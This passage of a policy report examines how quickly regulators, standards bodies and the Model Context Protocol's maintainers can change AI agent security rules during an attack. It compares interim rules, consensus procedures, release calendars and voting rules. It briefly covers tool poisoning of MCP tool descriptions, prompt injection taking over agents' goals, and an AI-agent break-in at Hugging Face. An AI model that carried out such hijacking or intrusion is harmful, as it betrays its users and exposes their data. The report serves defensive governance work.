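| HHS | Conditions for Medicare and Medicaid funding | Hospitals and other funded facilities | Interim final rule |
| Federal procurement officials | Terms of government contracts | Contractors | Interim procurement rule |
| Commerce Department | Export controls | Exporters of chips and certain other technology | Interim final rule |
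| New York's Department of Financial Services | Its cybersecurity regulation | Banks and insurers it supervises | Emergency rule, at first for up to 90 days |
| Federal Trade Commission | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Most companies | No quick route for a general rule, but it can sue individual companies |

HHS has the clearest precedent, because in *Biden v. Missouri* the Supreme Court accepted both its authority to issue the rule and its decision to do so before taking comments. If attackers were hijacking AI agents that handle prescriptions, the department could require hospitals to disconnect the affected tools. It would have to show a danger to patients' health or safety, so the rule could not cover an agent that only orders office supplies.

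Procurement rules would probably reach more AI developers. The main federal purchasing rules fall outside the Administrative Procedure Act, and the separate law on procurement has its own exception for urgent circumstances. In June 2023 officials used an interim rule to ban TikTok from devices that contractors use for federal work, and it took effect the day they published it. Congress had ordered a TikTok ban on government devices five months earlier. A similar rule could require contractors' agents to reject changed tool descriptions. Developers that sell to the government might then make the change for all their customers, although they wouldn't have to.

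In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on AI that set new export controls on advanced chips and on the trained weights of the most capable models. The deadline for complying with most of it was in May. Two days before that deadline, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls would in any case do little to help an American company whose agent is leaking data.

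Congress could authorise a named agency to issue interim rules on AI security before taking comments. The Congressional Research Service warns that courts have sometimes struggled to tell whether a statute replaces the ordinary comment procedure, and suggests that Congress state explicitly when it does. Congress did this in 2020, when it told the Small Business Administration to issue rules for the pandemic loan programme without regard to the notice requirements. A law for AI agents could include a similar exemption, with an expiry date, so the agency would not have to prove good cause in court while an attack was under way.

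## Amending a consensus standard outside its normal cycle

Unless Congress authorises an agency to write security rules for AI agents, most changes will have to come from the bodies that already write standards for them. Most of these bodies work by consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. Their ordinary procedure for amending a standard takes months even if nobody objects. Some have a faster emergency procedure, but an amended standard only helps once companies change their systems to match it. After researchers published a serious flaw in web encryption in 2014, the payment-card industry changed its standard within about six months but ended up giving companies another three years to comply.

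### The normal stages

At most standards bodies, a committee drafts a text, circulates it for comments, revises it and puts it to a vote. In their joint directives, ISO/IEC (2026) set a time for nearly every step:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (new standards only) | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparation | Experts write a working draft | No set time |
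| Committee | National members comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks, then up to 4 to compile the comments |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Up to 16 weeks to submit the text, then a 12-week vote |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | Up to 16 weeks to prepare it and 12 to send it out, then a 6-week vote |
| Publication | The central office publishes the standard | Up to 6 weeks |

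A committee can decide to start an amendment at any time, so an amendment skips the proposal vote but goes through the other stages. If members comment for the usual eight weeks and every later step takes as long as the rules allow, the amendment takes 80 weeks, plus the time experts spend writing the first draft and settling disagreements over it. Comments and votes take up 26 of those weeks. Staff and committee officers have the other 54 to compile comments, edit the text and send it out, so a standards body could save a lot of time without shortening the comment period.

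The fastest possible amendment takes about three months. The chair can omit the committee stage, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication, which leaves a single vote of 12 weeks. But if a national body spots a technical mistake during that vote, correcting it requires another vote of at least six weeks, so in an emergency members might prefer to leave a small mistake in the text. At the other extreme, the central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although it can grant one extension of up to a year.

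One opponent cannot block a text. Approval requires two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The committee must answer every comment, and its leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they may go ahead if they fail.

In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards and sets minimum procedures for them. Under the rules of ANSI (2025), a developer announces each project and waits 30 days for comments. If someone objects that the project duplicates or conflicts with another standard, the developer has up to 90 days to hold a discussion and another 30 to report on it. The developer can put a draft out for public review only after these steps, so a single objection can delay that review by up to four months.

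Handling later objections also takes time. The developer must try to resolve each one and tell the objector the result in writing. It must also show unresolved objections to the voting members, who may then change their votes. Any substantive change to the draft goes out for public comment again. An opponent who thinks the developer didn't follow the procedure can appeal, and the developer must finish hearing the appeal before it asks ANSI for final approval.

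These steps protect people affected by a standard who have little influence over the committee. For instance, a small company that makes software for agents could point out that a proposed rule would work only with a larger competitor's product. The same steps would also let a company with a vulnerable product delay a rule against that product.

Developers can avoid part of the delay by putting a standard under what ANSI calls continuous maintenance, which keeps it permanently open for comment. They do not have to announce each revision as a new project, a step that can take four months. This would suit a standard for agents, though a revision would still need public review and a vote.

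### Shortcuts at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC have several quicker procedures, but most cannot add a security requirement to an existing standard. For example, the central office can issue a correction without a vote, but only to fix an error or ambiguity that the committee introduced by accident and that could lead people to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely. The rules do not allow corrections to outdated information, and a new attack usually makes a rule outdated, so this procedure could rarely be used. If MCP had been an ISO standard, a correction might have been possible for tool poisoning, because its maintainers could have argued that they accidentally left descriptions out of the rule on untrusted annotations.

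A committee can also publish a clarification, normally within four weeks of accepting a request. It explains how to apply the standard but cannot change any requirement. This could still help during an attack. For example, if the standard already required users' informed consent, the committee could explain that a dialog hiding part of what the agent sends does not meet that requirement.

A committee with an urgent need can issue a Publicly Available Specification, a separate document that can contain its own requirements. It needs only a simple majority in an eight-week vote, and the committee may skip the earlier drafting stages. If an outside organisation has already published a suitable text, the chair can start the vote without asking the committee first. A committee could therefore adopt another group's advice on tool poisoning in about two months. The specification must not conflict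 with an existing international standard, and it lapses after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another kind of document. A company certified to ISO 42001 would not have to follow it unless its customers or certifier asked it to.

The most promising option for AI agents is a maintenance agency, a small group with delegated authority to update a document that the committee expects to change often. The committee is supposed to request one early, because the organisations' management board has to approve the group's members, its rules and any power to issue amendments. A committee could put its general security requirements in the main standard and leave a list of prohibited features to the agency. The full membership would then have time, before an attack, to debate how much power to delegate.

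### Tentative Interim Amendments

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which manages more than 300 US codes and standards, has a procedure for urgent changes to a published text, called the Tentative Interim Amendment (TIA). Anyone may propose a TIA, but a member of the responsible committee must agree in writing that NFPA should process it. The member does not have to vote for it. In one case, NFPA (2023) named a code consultant as the proposer and someone from a process-safety company as the person who agreed.

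The association then publishes the proposal for comment, and the technical committee votes separately on whether the change has technical merit and whether it is an emergency. At least three-quarters of the voting members must say yes to both, according to an NFPA notice. For some documents, a second committee that coordinates related texts also votes. The association's Standards Council reviews the votes and public comments and decides whether to issue the amendment.

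Suppose all 24 members of a committee vote. If 20 think the change is technically sound but only 17 think it is an emergency, it fails, because each question needs 18 votes. The proposer can try again in the next ordinary revision. The vote on urgency makes it harder for members to use the fast procedure for changes that are merely convenient, or that they expect to lose after a longer debate. It also requires the committee to judge how urgent the problem is, which an ordinary vote on the text does not.

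A tentative interim amendment (TIA) is "tentative" because it has not been through the full process and "interim" because it applies only until the next edition. It automatically becomes a proposal for that edition, and the committee debates it like any other proposal. This solves the problem US agencies have with interim rules they never make final. The proposer does not have to remember to raise the issue again, and a bad amendment expires unless the committee votes to keep it.

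The association uses the procedure routinely. HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update* for one week in April 2026 reported on two TIAs. One, which would change storage requirements for flammable liquids, passed its ballot on 9 March. The other would amend the 2024 and 2027 editions of the code for health care facilities. Committees were already amending 2027 editions in early 2026, so some TIAs may serve mainly to fix recent texts.

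The procedure is too slow for the first days of an attack. In the 2023 case, the association announced the proposal in the May/June issue of its newsletter and took comments until 12 July, after which the Standards Council still had to decide. It saved some time by opening the committee's ballot before the comments were in, but members who voted early could not have read them. A body that writes standards for agents could copy the two votes, the automatic review and the overlap between voting and comments, but it would need a much shorter comment period. It should also tell members what counts as an emergency, and could base that definition on the triage questions about real victims and available stopgaps.

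### How long it took to retire SSL 3.0

SSL and its successor, TLS, are protocols that encrypt traffic between browsers and websites. On 14 October 2014, *This POODLE bites* (Möller, 2014) described an attack on SSL 3.0, which was then nearly 18 years old. Most websites had newer versions, but browsers retried failed connections with older ones. An attacker on the network could therefore make connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, then work out the contents of the encrypted messages.

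No patch could repair SSL 3.0 itself. *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) explains that TLS corrects this kind of flaw through extensions, which SSL 3.0 does not have. Everyone had to stop using the protocol, but switching it off at once would have broken some websites. As a stopgap, Möller recommended a signal that prevents an attacker from forcing browsers back to an older version. Chrome and Google's servers had supported the signal since February, so Google had good evidence that it caused no compatibility problems.

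Two bodies then changed their standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, banned SSL 3.0 in RFC 7568 (Barnes et al.). The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by five payment-card companies, published version 3.1 of PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments.

| Date | Event | Days since POODLE's publication |
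|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2014 | Google publishes POODLE and starts testing a change to Chrome | 0 |
| 9 December 2014 | IETF working group posts its first draft of the ban | 56 |
| 13 April 2015 | IETF's steering group approves the ban | 181 |
| 15 April 2015 | PCI DSS 3.1 appears, with a deadline of 30 June 2016 | 183 |
| 25 June 2015 | RFC 7568 appears | 254 |
| 18 December 2015 | The Council announces that it will move the deadline | 430 |
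| 30 June 2016 | Original deadline | 625 |
| 30 June 2018 | New deadline | 1,355 |

Ropes & Gray's *PCI SSC Releases Version 3.1 of Data Security Standard* (2015) called the new version an unusually quick follow-up because most of version 3.0 had become mandatory only three and a half months earlier. According to Jones Day's *PCI DSS Version 3.1* (2015), NIST had concluded in April 2014 that SSL and TLS 1.0 were no longer strong enough for servers that support government-only applications, which may have given the Council a head start. The Council released version 3.1 about a year after NIST's conclusion.

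The IETF's text was seven pages long and had strong support, but it still took 254 days. The document history in IETF's *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (2015) shows that consultation took 39 of those days, with 25 for the working group's final call for comments and 14 for the call to the whole organisation. Another 73 days passed between the steering group's approval and the publication date given in RFC Editor's *RFC 7568 on Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (2015). As at ISO, speeding up editing would have saved more time than shortening consultation.

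Companies' practice took far longer to change than the standard's text. The Council originally gave companies 442 days from the publication of version 3.1 to comply, and later extended this to 1,172 days, more than six times as long as it had taken to publish the new version. The whole process lasted almost four years. If the Council had published version 3.1 a month after POODLE and allowed the same time to comply, the final deadline would have come only five months sooner.

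The Council postponed the deadline even though it had consulted the industry before setting it. Its general manager said the migration was technically simple but raised many business problems (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015). Merchants were also dealing with new chip cards, mobile payments and another change in encryption, and the Council did not want security rules to make them turn customers away. Some payment companies served thousands of international customers with different configurations.

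The Council's requirement was also broader than the IETF's. RFC 7568 banned only SSL 3.0, whereas the card standard set one deadline for both SSL and early versions of TLS, which probably made the migration harder. The Council might have been able to keep the 2016 deadline for SSL 3.0 and give companies longer to replace TLS 1.0. An emergency amendment for agents could have the same problem if it set a single schedule for addressing a new attack and a list of older concerns.

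The extension did not let everyone wait until 2018. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) set out different duties for different businesses:

- New systems had to use TLS 1.1 or later from the start.
- Payment processors and other service providers had to offer TLS 1.1 or later by June 2016, so that merchants who were ready could switch.
- A business that had not finished migrating needed a written plan to reduce its risk in the meantime. Without one, it could fail its security scan.
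- Payment terminals could keep the old protocols even after 2018 if someone had verified that the known attacks did not work on them.

The card industry's approach is a good model for the maintainers of agent standards. They could ban a dangerous feature in new agents immediately, give the makers of shared software a few weeks to offer a safe alternative, and allow existing users longer to switch. If attackers were already stealing data, that last period would have to be much shorter than the card industry's.

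By March 2015, before either body had finished its text, the chair handling the IETF draft wrote that many systems had already started disabling SSL 3.0. The compliance deadline therefore does not show when most companies stopped using it. Publicity about the attack and changes to browsers may have prompted those early moves more than the new standards did. The deadlines mattered mainly for businesses that would otherwise have put the work off. A November 2015 survey cited in the Council's bulletin found inadequate security at 67% of websites, but the bulletin did not break that figure down by cause.

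### A 90-day deadline for the electricity grid

A regulator can speed up a consensus body by giving it a deadline. On 7 March 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for the power grid, to file a standard on physical security within 90 days. Troutman Energy Report (2014) noted that existing standards did not require grid companies to take reasonable steps against physical attacks.

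NERC's rules allowed its standards committee to waive parts of the normal procedure. Two weeks after the order, the committee cut the comment period from 45 days to 15 and scheduled the first ballot for the last five of those days, according to NERC (2014). It also shortened the final ballot from ten days to five. The new standard, CIP-014-1, won 82% approval in the first ballot, which closed on 24 April. NERC reported almost 86% approval in the final ballot, which closed on 5 May. NERC filed the standard on 23 May, 77 days after the order and 13 days before the deadline.

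FERC then took longer to approve the standard than NERC had taken to write it. It published a proposal in July to approve CIP-014-1 and the final rule on 25 November, 186 days after the filing. The rule took effect 60 days later. The deadline applied only to NERC's part, so the full process took more than ten months.

The fast draft had at least one flaw. Its first requirement tells grid companies to identify their critical facilities, but the word "widespread" left the test unclear. A company could perhaps have used that wording to leave a facility off its list. In the final rule, FERC (2014) approved the standard but directed NERC to make one change, removing the word. NERC's *Reliability Standard CIP-014-2 Petition* explains that the change would help companies identify the right facilities and help NERC enforce the standard consistently.

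The shorter comment period may have let this mistake through, but there is no way to be sure. A company that benefited from the vague wording would have had little reason to object to it, even if NERC had taken comments for longer. FERC found the problem in its own slower review, after the members had approved the text by a large majority.

Correcting the standard took twice as long as drafting, balloting and filing it, presumably because NERC was no longer working to a 90-day deadline. NERC's *Project 2014-04 Physical Security* (2015) records that the new version passed its final ballot with 92% approval on 29 April 2015, which was 155 days after FERC published its final rule. Maintainers of an agent standard who adopt an emergency text should therefore schedule a second vote at the same time, so that they don't have to start a new project to fix a single word.

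## How AI agent standards are changed today

Eight people decide what goes into the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to reach their tools. Once a proposal is ready, they can vote on it within a week. But from March 2027 they plan to publish new versions only twice a year, so an approved change may wait months to take effect, and an unsafe feature can stay in the specification for a year or two. Among other standards for agents, one certification scheme revises its requirements every quarter, while European standards missed their first deadline in April 2025.

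### Who decides what goes into MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, eight Core Maintainers decide on changes to the specification. They include the two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and meet every two weeks. They serve as individuals, so no company has a reserved seat.

A proposal passes only if more than half of the whole group votes for it, which currently means five of the eight members. Under the Model Context Protocol guidelines on proposals, abstentions and absences do not count as votes in favour, so a proposal with four supporters, one opponent and three people away does not pass. Its author can revise it and try again. The five-vote threshold could be a problem in an emergency, when some members may be travelling or busy with their own employer's response to the attack. The vote also stays open for seven days, even if everyone votes in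 the first hour.

Either Lead Maintainer can veto any decision, including one to remove an unsafe feature, so one person can block an urgent change that the other seven support. The project expects Lead Maintainers to explain their vetoes publicly. They can also step in when the Core Maintainers cannot reach a decision, which might save time.

### How a proposal becomes part of the specification

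The project introduced its formal procedure for changes, the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), on 31 July 2025. The Model Context Protocol (2025) blog described it as the main way for anyone to propose a change. By late 2026, a proposal had to go through these steps:

1. A working group that covers the subject agrees to sponsor the proposal. The Core Maintainers can sponsor one themselves, but they rarely do.
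2. The author builds a working prototype that reviewers can run.
3. The release managers, who run the calendar, schedule a review meeting and publish its agenda two weeks ahead.
4. The Core Maintainers review the proposal and vote. If it changes materially during the vote, it goes back to review and the votes lapse.
5. The author writes the new specification text. If the change affects how software behaves, someone also adds a test for it to the project's test suite.

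The meeting notice and the vote together take three weeks. The prototype and the test take longer, but they help catch bad rules, because nobody can write a useful test for a requirement that gives client software nothing to do.

Urgent proposals get no formal priority. Release managers order the queue first by how well each proposal fits the project's roadmap, then by the date it was ready. Most of the security work planned on the roadmap, as updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is about how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. A proposal about poisoned tool descriptions might have to wait behind that work.

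Proposals are also public from an early stage. Researchers report vulnerabilities to the project privately, and a maintainer who learns that attackers are exploiting one must alert a Core or Lead Maintainer immediately, according to the Model Context Protocol page on contributors' roles. But if the fix requires changing the specification, its author posts the draft on GitHub, where reviewers comment on it and attackers could read it months before the release. The guidelines have no confidential route for such a proposal, so the maintainers would have to improvise one.

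Bug fixes and clarifications to MCP need no formal proposal. Its maintainers could probably have responded to tool poisoning by clarifying that clients should distrust tool descriptions as well as annotations, because the specification's overview already covered both. As of 2025, the project's versioning guide also allowed backward-compatible changes to the current version after its release, so the clarification might not have had to wait for a new version. A rule that clients must refuse a changed description would have needed a full proposal, because software that complied with the old text could violate the new rule.

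### The twelve-month rule for removing a feature

Sometimes rewording a standard cannot make a feature safe, and the maintainers have to remove the feature. They first deprecate it, marking it for removal while it still works. The Model Context Protocol's policy lets maintainers deprecate a feature if it poses a security risk they cannot reduce in place, if something better has replaced it, if hardly anyone uses it, or for any other reason they think appropriate.

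A proposal to deprecate a feature must explain what developers should use instead, or state that they need no replacement. If it names a replacement, that replacement must be in the specification by the time the deprecation takes effect. This rule protects developers, but it could delay an emergency proposal if nobody has designed a safer alternative yet.

The feature then stays in the specification for at least twelve months, counted from the release of the version that marks it as deprecated rather than from the vote. After that, the maintainers may remove it in the next regular version or leave it deprecated for longer.

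According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that introduced the policy, the twelve-month period was meant to cover two six-month releases, one for the makers of software kits to support the change and one for everyone else to adopt it. At a meeting in New York on 31 March 2026, large companies that use MCP had called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". Some maintainers were reluctant to promise more than a year because agents are changing quickly.

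The policy has an exception for an active security risk, which has two conditions:

- Someone has published a security advisory about the vulnerability, or documented its use against real victims.
- No mitigation exists that would leave the feature in place.

If both conditions hold, the Core Maintainers can approve a shorter period, subject to the Lead Maintainers' veto. They record the decision in the original proposal or in a short new one. Even then, at least 90 days must pass between the release that deprecates the feature and its removal.

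Partial mitigations, such as those for tool poisoning, make the second condition hard to apply. A company that depends on an unsafe feature could argue that a partial mitigation is enough to rule out the faster route. The maintainers should decide in advance how much protection a mitigation has to provide, because they will have less time to settle the question during an attack.

Faster removal would not have ended tool poisoning. An agent needs a description of each tool to know how to use it, so the maintainers could not have removed descriptions without breaking much of what MCP does. The exception is most useful for features that agents can do without.

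A feature can keep working after it is removed from the standard's text, because makers of software kits may retain it for customers who use older versions of the protocol. In April 2025, telling users of a vulnerable client to disconnect untrusted servers would have helped them more than even the fastest possible removal.

### The release calendar

On 11 November 2026, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that the project would generally publish new versions on the last Tuesday of March and September. The next version, previously planned for December 2026, is now due on 30 March 2027. A proposal that misses its deadline moves to a later release, so it cannot delay everyone else's work.

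The stages before the September 2027 release should fall roughly on these dates:

| Stage | Date | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning begins | Late January | Everything |
| Core Maintainers start reviews | Late March | Everything |
| Soft freeze | Mid-July | Fixes and clarifications to proposals already in the release |
| Test versions of the main software kits | Mid-August | The same |
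| Hard freeze | Late August | Critical security fixes and defects serious enough to block the release |
| Release | 28 September | Nothing |

After the hard freeze, every fix needs a full vote of the Core Maintainers. The announcement does not mention new security fixes in the six weeks between the soft and hard freezes, but critical ones are presumably allowed then, since they can still be accepted after the hard freeze.

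The calendar makes releases more predictable but not always more frequent. The project's 2025 versions came out on 26 March, 18 June and 25 November, 84 and 160 days apart. The July 2026 version followed 245 days later, and the March 2027 version will come another 245 days after that. From then on, releases should usually be 182 days apart.

The governance page and the November announcement neither provide for nor forbid an extra release between these dates. The detailed procedure is in SEP-3398, a proposal the Model Context Protocol index lists as accepted. The timeline below assumes the maintainers keep to the two announced dates each year.

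### A flaw found on 1 April 2027

Suppose a researcher finds on 1 April 2027 that attackers can abuse an optional feature of MCP, and that no mitigation would make the feature safe. The researcher reports it privately the same day and sets a 30-day disclosure window.

| Date | What happens | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Private report | 0 |
| 1 May 2027 | Researcher publishes the flaw | 30 |
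| Mid-July 2027 | Deadline for the maintainers to approve and merge an ordinary proposal | About 104 |
| 28 September 2027 | New version deprecates the feature | 180 |
| 27 December 2027 | The 90-day minimum ends, but no release is due | 270 |
| 28 March 2028 | Expedited removal | 362 |
| 26 September 2028 | Release comes two days too early for ordinary removal | 544 |
| 27 March 2029 | Ordinary removal | 726 |

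The flaw would be public for 150 days before the text changed and for 332 days before the fastest removal. The maintainers might persuade the researcher to wait, but five extra months is a long time to ask someone to keep a flaw secret. They would do better to publish a warning by 1 May that tells developers to turn the feature off, while they finish the permanent change.

The release schedule more than doubles the 90-day minimum wait in the exception for security risks. If a feature is deprecated in the September release, the 90 days end on 27 December, but the feature has to stay in the specification until the next release in March, 182 days after it was deprecated. Shortening the minimum would not help unless the maintainers also allowed an extra release.

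Ordinary removal takes 18 months after deprecation because of how the release dates fall. The last Tuesday of September is the 28th in 2027 and the 26th in 2028. If the maintainers count twelve months to the day, the September 2028 release comes two days too early to remove a feature deprecated in September 2027, and the feature stays until March 2029. This will happen often, because the last Tuesday of a month usually falls a day or two earlier than it did the year before. The maintainers could avoid the delay by counting two releases instead of twelve months, or by publishing a few days late.

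The date of discovery matters almost as much as the length of the procedure. A flaw reported on 1 April leaves the maintainers over three months before the soft freeze. If the report came on 15 July and needed a new proposal, the change would probably miss the September release and appear in March 2028, 257 days after the report. But if the report came on 5 September and the Core Maintainers accepted a critical fix, the new text could appear within 23 days. An attacker who knows the calendar could exploit a flaw just after a freeze to have the most time before the standard changes.

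Extra releases would shorten all these times. If the maintainers published one on 15 April 2027 to deprecate the feature, the 90-day minimum would end on 14 July, and a second extra release could remove the feature that day, for a total of 104 days instead of 362. This schedule would leave makers of software kits very little time to prepare, so extra releases should be rare and contain only the security change.

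The maintainers could add a provision for emergency releases to their rules fairly quickly. SEP-3398 went from proposal on 17 September to the public announcement in under eight weeks. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) requires at least five days for comments on changes to the governance rules, and approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, currently six of eight. Soria Parra considered a 30-day comment period excessive for a group that meets every two weeks. Amendments also need approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation entity that hosts the project.

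### What software kits can fix sooner

Many developers build their clients and servers with a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for the protocol. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for the best-supported kits. Automated systems probably make many of those downloads, so the figure is not a count of users. Still, a fix in a popular kit can reach a lot of software.

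The official kits have deadlines for critical bugs, which include any vulnerability that scores at least 7.0 on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets different deadlines according to how well supported a kit is:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and label a new report | 2 business days | 1 month | No deadline |
| Fix a critical bug | 7 days | 2 weeks | No deadline |
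| Longest total time | About 11 days if a weekend intervenes | About 6 weeks | No limit |

The totals are longer than the stated deadlines because the time allowed for a fix starts only when a maintainer labels the bug critical. A Tier 2 kit could therefore take longer than a 30-day disclosure window without missing a deadline. The penalty for missing a deadline is also mild, since the project may move a kit to a lower tier if problems go unaddressed for two months.

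Developers who use a Tier 3 kit have no guarantee. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, an August 2026 audit put the kit for the PHP programming language in this tier. The kit passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, mostly because of login problems. A company whose agent handles payments would be wise to check its kit's tier before an attack.

A kit's maintainers can fix a flaw in its code without changing the specification. They can also reduce the harm from a flaw in the protocol. For tool poisoning, a kit could save a fingerprint of each tool's description and warn the application when a description changes. MCP's July 2026 version makes false alarms less likely, although its maintainers presented the changes as improvements to performance and reliability. Servers now list their tools in a consistent order, and the list no longer varies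 between connections, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog.

A kit's maintainers have less freedom to remove an unsafe feature. Tier 1 kits must implement every non-experimental feature, including optional ones, and pass all the project's tests. If a kit dropped the feature before the specification did, it could fail a test, and after four weeks of failures the project could demote it. Maintainers could instead keep the feature but turn it off by default. The project should also suspend the relevant test during an emergency, so that maintainers don't have to choose between protecting users and keeping their kit's status.

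A kit with a seven-day deadline can make a fix available long before the specification changes. Developers then have to install the new version and send it to their own users, so the patch gap may last much longer than a week.

### A feature that lasted 84 days

MCP's maintainers have removed features much faster than the current rules normally allow. The March 2025 version added JSON-RPC batching, which let software send several messages together, and the June 2025 version removed it 84 days later without deprecating it first. Under the current rules, a feature added on 30 March 2027 could be deprecated that September at the earliest. It would normally stay for 728 days, until 27 March 2029, nearly nine times as long as batching lasted.

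The old approach was quick because the maintainers had made no promises to developers. Developers who had added batching to a product in the spring had to remove it in the summer, and could not know which feature might be removed next. The proposal for the twelve-month rule cites this episode as one of its reasons.

Still, the old approach had an advantage for new features. The designers of a three-month-old feature have had little time to discover how attackers might abuse it, and few products depend on it, so removing it does less damage. The proposal mentions a possible category of experimental features with a shorter waiting period or none, but leaves the question for later. Such a category would help with security because the maintainers could withdraw a new feature at the next release if it proved unsafe.

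In the July 2026 release, which introduced the twelve-month rule, the maintainers also removed the handshake without deprecating it first. The handshake was the exchange of messages that opened a connection between client and server. Companies could keep using older versions of the protocol for a time, which softened the effect. The maintainers have yet to show how strictly they will apply the new policy when a popular feature turns out to be dangerous.

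### How quickly other standards change

Some other standards for agents can change faster than MCP, but most of those are not binding. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme of work, so it has no single text to amend. NIST takes a while to revise its guidance documents. It published a taxonomy of attacks on AI in March 2025, and comments on its latest draft on the subject close 21 months later, on 18 December 2026.

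US agencies can act faster when they issue new voluntary guidance, which does not have to go through notice and comment. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published their *Key Practices* on preparing for and responding to incidents involving agents, about three months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is quick for a document from three agencies, although the timing alone does not show that the break-in prompted it. Three months is still too slow to help with the first wave of an attack, so this kind of guidance is most useful when it covers preparations that apply to many attacks.

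OWASP published its list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Its older list, for applications built on language models, first came out in August 2023, and the next major edition followed 15 months later, in November 2024. These lists don't need constant revision because their categories are broad. The first risk on the agentic list is attackers taking over an agent's goals, which would cover most new kinds of prompt injection. But a company can address that category in general terms and still be vulnerable to a new attack.

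The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company revises AIUC-1, its certification standard for agents, every quarter, and certified agents need new technical tests at least once a quarter. If someone found a flaw just after a revision, the next one would be about three months away, half the usual wait between MCP's releases from March 2027. The standard binds only companies that choose certification or whose customers demand it. Those customers should ask which quarter's requirements an agent last passed, because a certificate issued before an attack appeared shows little about whether the agent can resist it.

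The *Versioning Policy* of MSSS, a small community security standard for MCP, promises even faster changes, with an emergency update within seven days of a critical vulnerability or incident. The standard is only at version 0.1.0, so this promise is largely untested. The policy classifies the emergency update as a "patch" release, but new security controls belong in "minor" releases, which normally come out quarterly. A minor release can come out early for a critical update, but the policy doesn't commit to releasing it within seven days. Larger bodies could copy the deadline if they also state that an emergency update may contain a new requirement.

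Europe's rules for AI carry more legal weight and change more slowly. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025 and expects to review it at least every two years. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Signatories commit to assessing and reducing serious risks, but the code doesn't prescribe a particular filter, so they can respond to a new jailbreak without waiting for a revision. The code would help less against tool poisoning, since many of the affected clients are made by companies that do not develop models.

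The AI Act's harmonised standards have been slower. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them by the end of April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry vote could go to publication without the usual second vote.

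These measures remove some of the delay but give members fewer chances to catch a mistake. A draft that passes the enquiry can still contain an unclear requirement, as the US electricity grid's standard did after two successful ballots. The measures applied to first editions that were already late, and did not create a standing procedure for responding to new attacks. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission still has to cite it in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply.

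| Standard or guidance | How often it changes | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP specification | Every six months from March 2027 | Software must use its message format to connect, but can ignore its security rules |
| NIST's guidance | No fixed interval; 21 months or more between recent texts on attacks | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| The agencies' *Key Practices* | New in October 2026 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
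| OWASP's agentic list | New in December 2025; a similar list took 15 months to revise | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| AIUC-1 | Every quarter | Companies that hold or want the certificate |
| EU code of practice | Review at least every two years | Developers of general-purpose models that sign it |
| European harmonised standards | Years for a first edition | Companies that want the legal presumption of compliance |

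Slower standards could rely on faster ones for the details that change often. A harmonised standard could require companies to check for new attacks every week and be able to disconnect an agent's tools within a day. A certification scheme could keep the list of specific tests and update it every quarter, or sooner if attackers were already using a new method.

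## What unanimity and other voting rules do to speed

Requiring every member's consent, rather than a majority's, can make an emergency change to a standard take several times as long to approve. In a simple model of a nine-member committee whose members each need ten days on average to decide, unanimous agreement takes 28 days, while getting five votes takes only 7.5 days. Two international bodies became much faster after they began treating silence as consent, so that a change now goes through unless members object by a set date.

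### Six ways to decide

| Rule | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member |
| Consensus | An important group whose objections nobody has resolved, unless the chair decides to go ahead |
| Supermajority | A fixed minority, such as a third |
| Simple majority | Half the voters |
| Single-person veto | One named person, such as either of MCP's Lead Maintainers |
| Tacit acceptance | Enough members who object before a set date |

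Consensus, as ISO and IEC define it, does not require unanimity. Opposition prevents consensus only if it is sustained and comes from an "important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide who counts as an important part, and an objection counts as sustained only if members maintain it at minuted meetings. In the formal ballots that follow, ISO and IEC do not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments.

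The IETF avoids voting altogether. It has no formal members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a working group's chair looks for "rough consensus", which exists once the group has properly considered every technical objection, even if it has not accepted them all. The chair is supposed to judge the arguments and ignore the number of people on each side.

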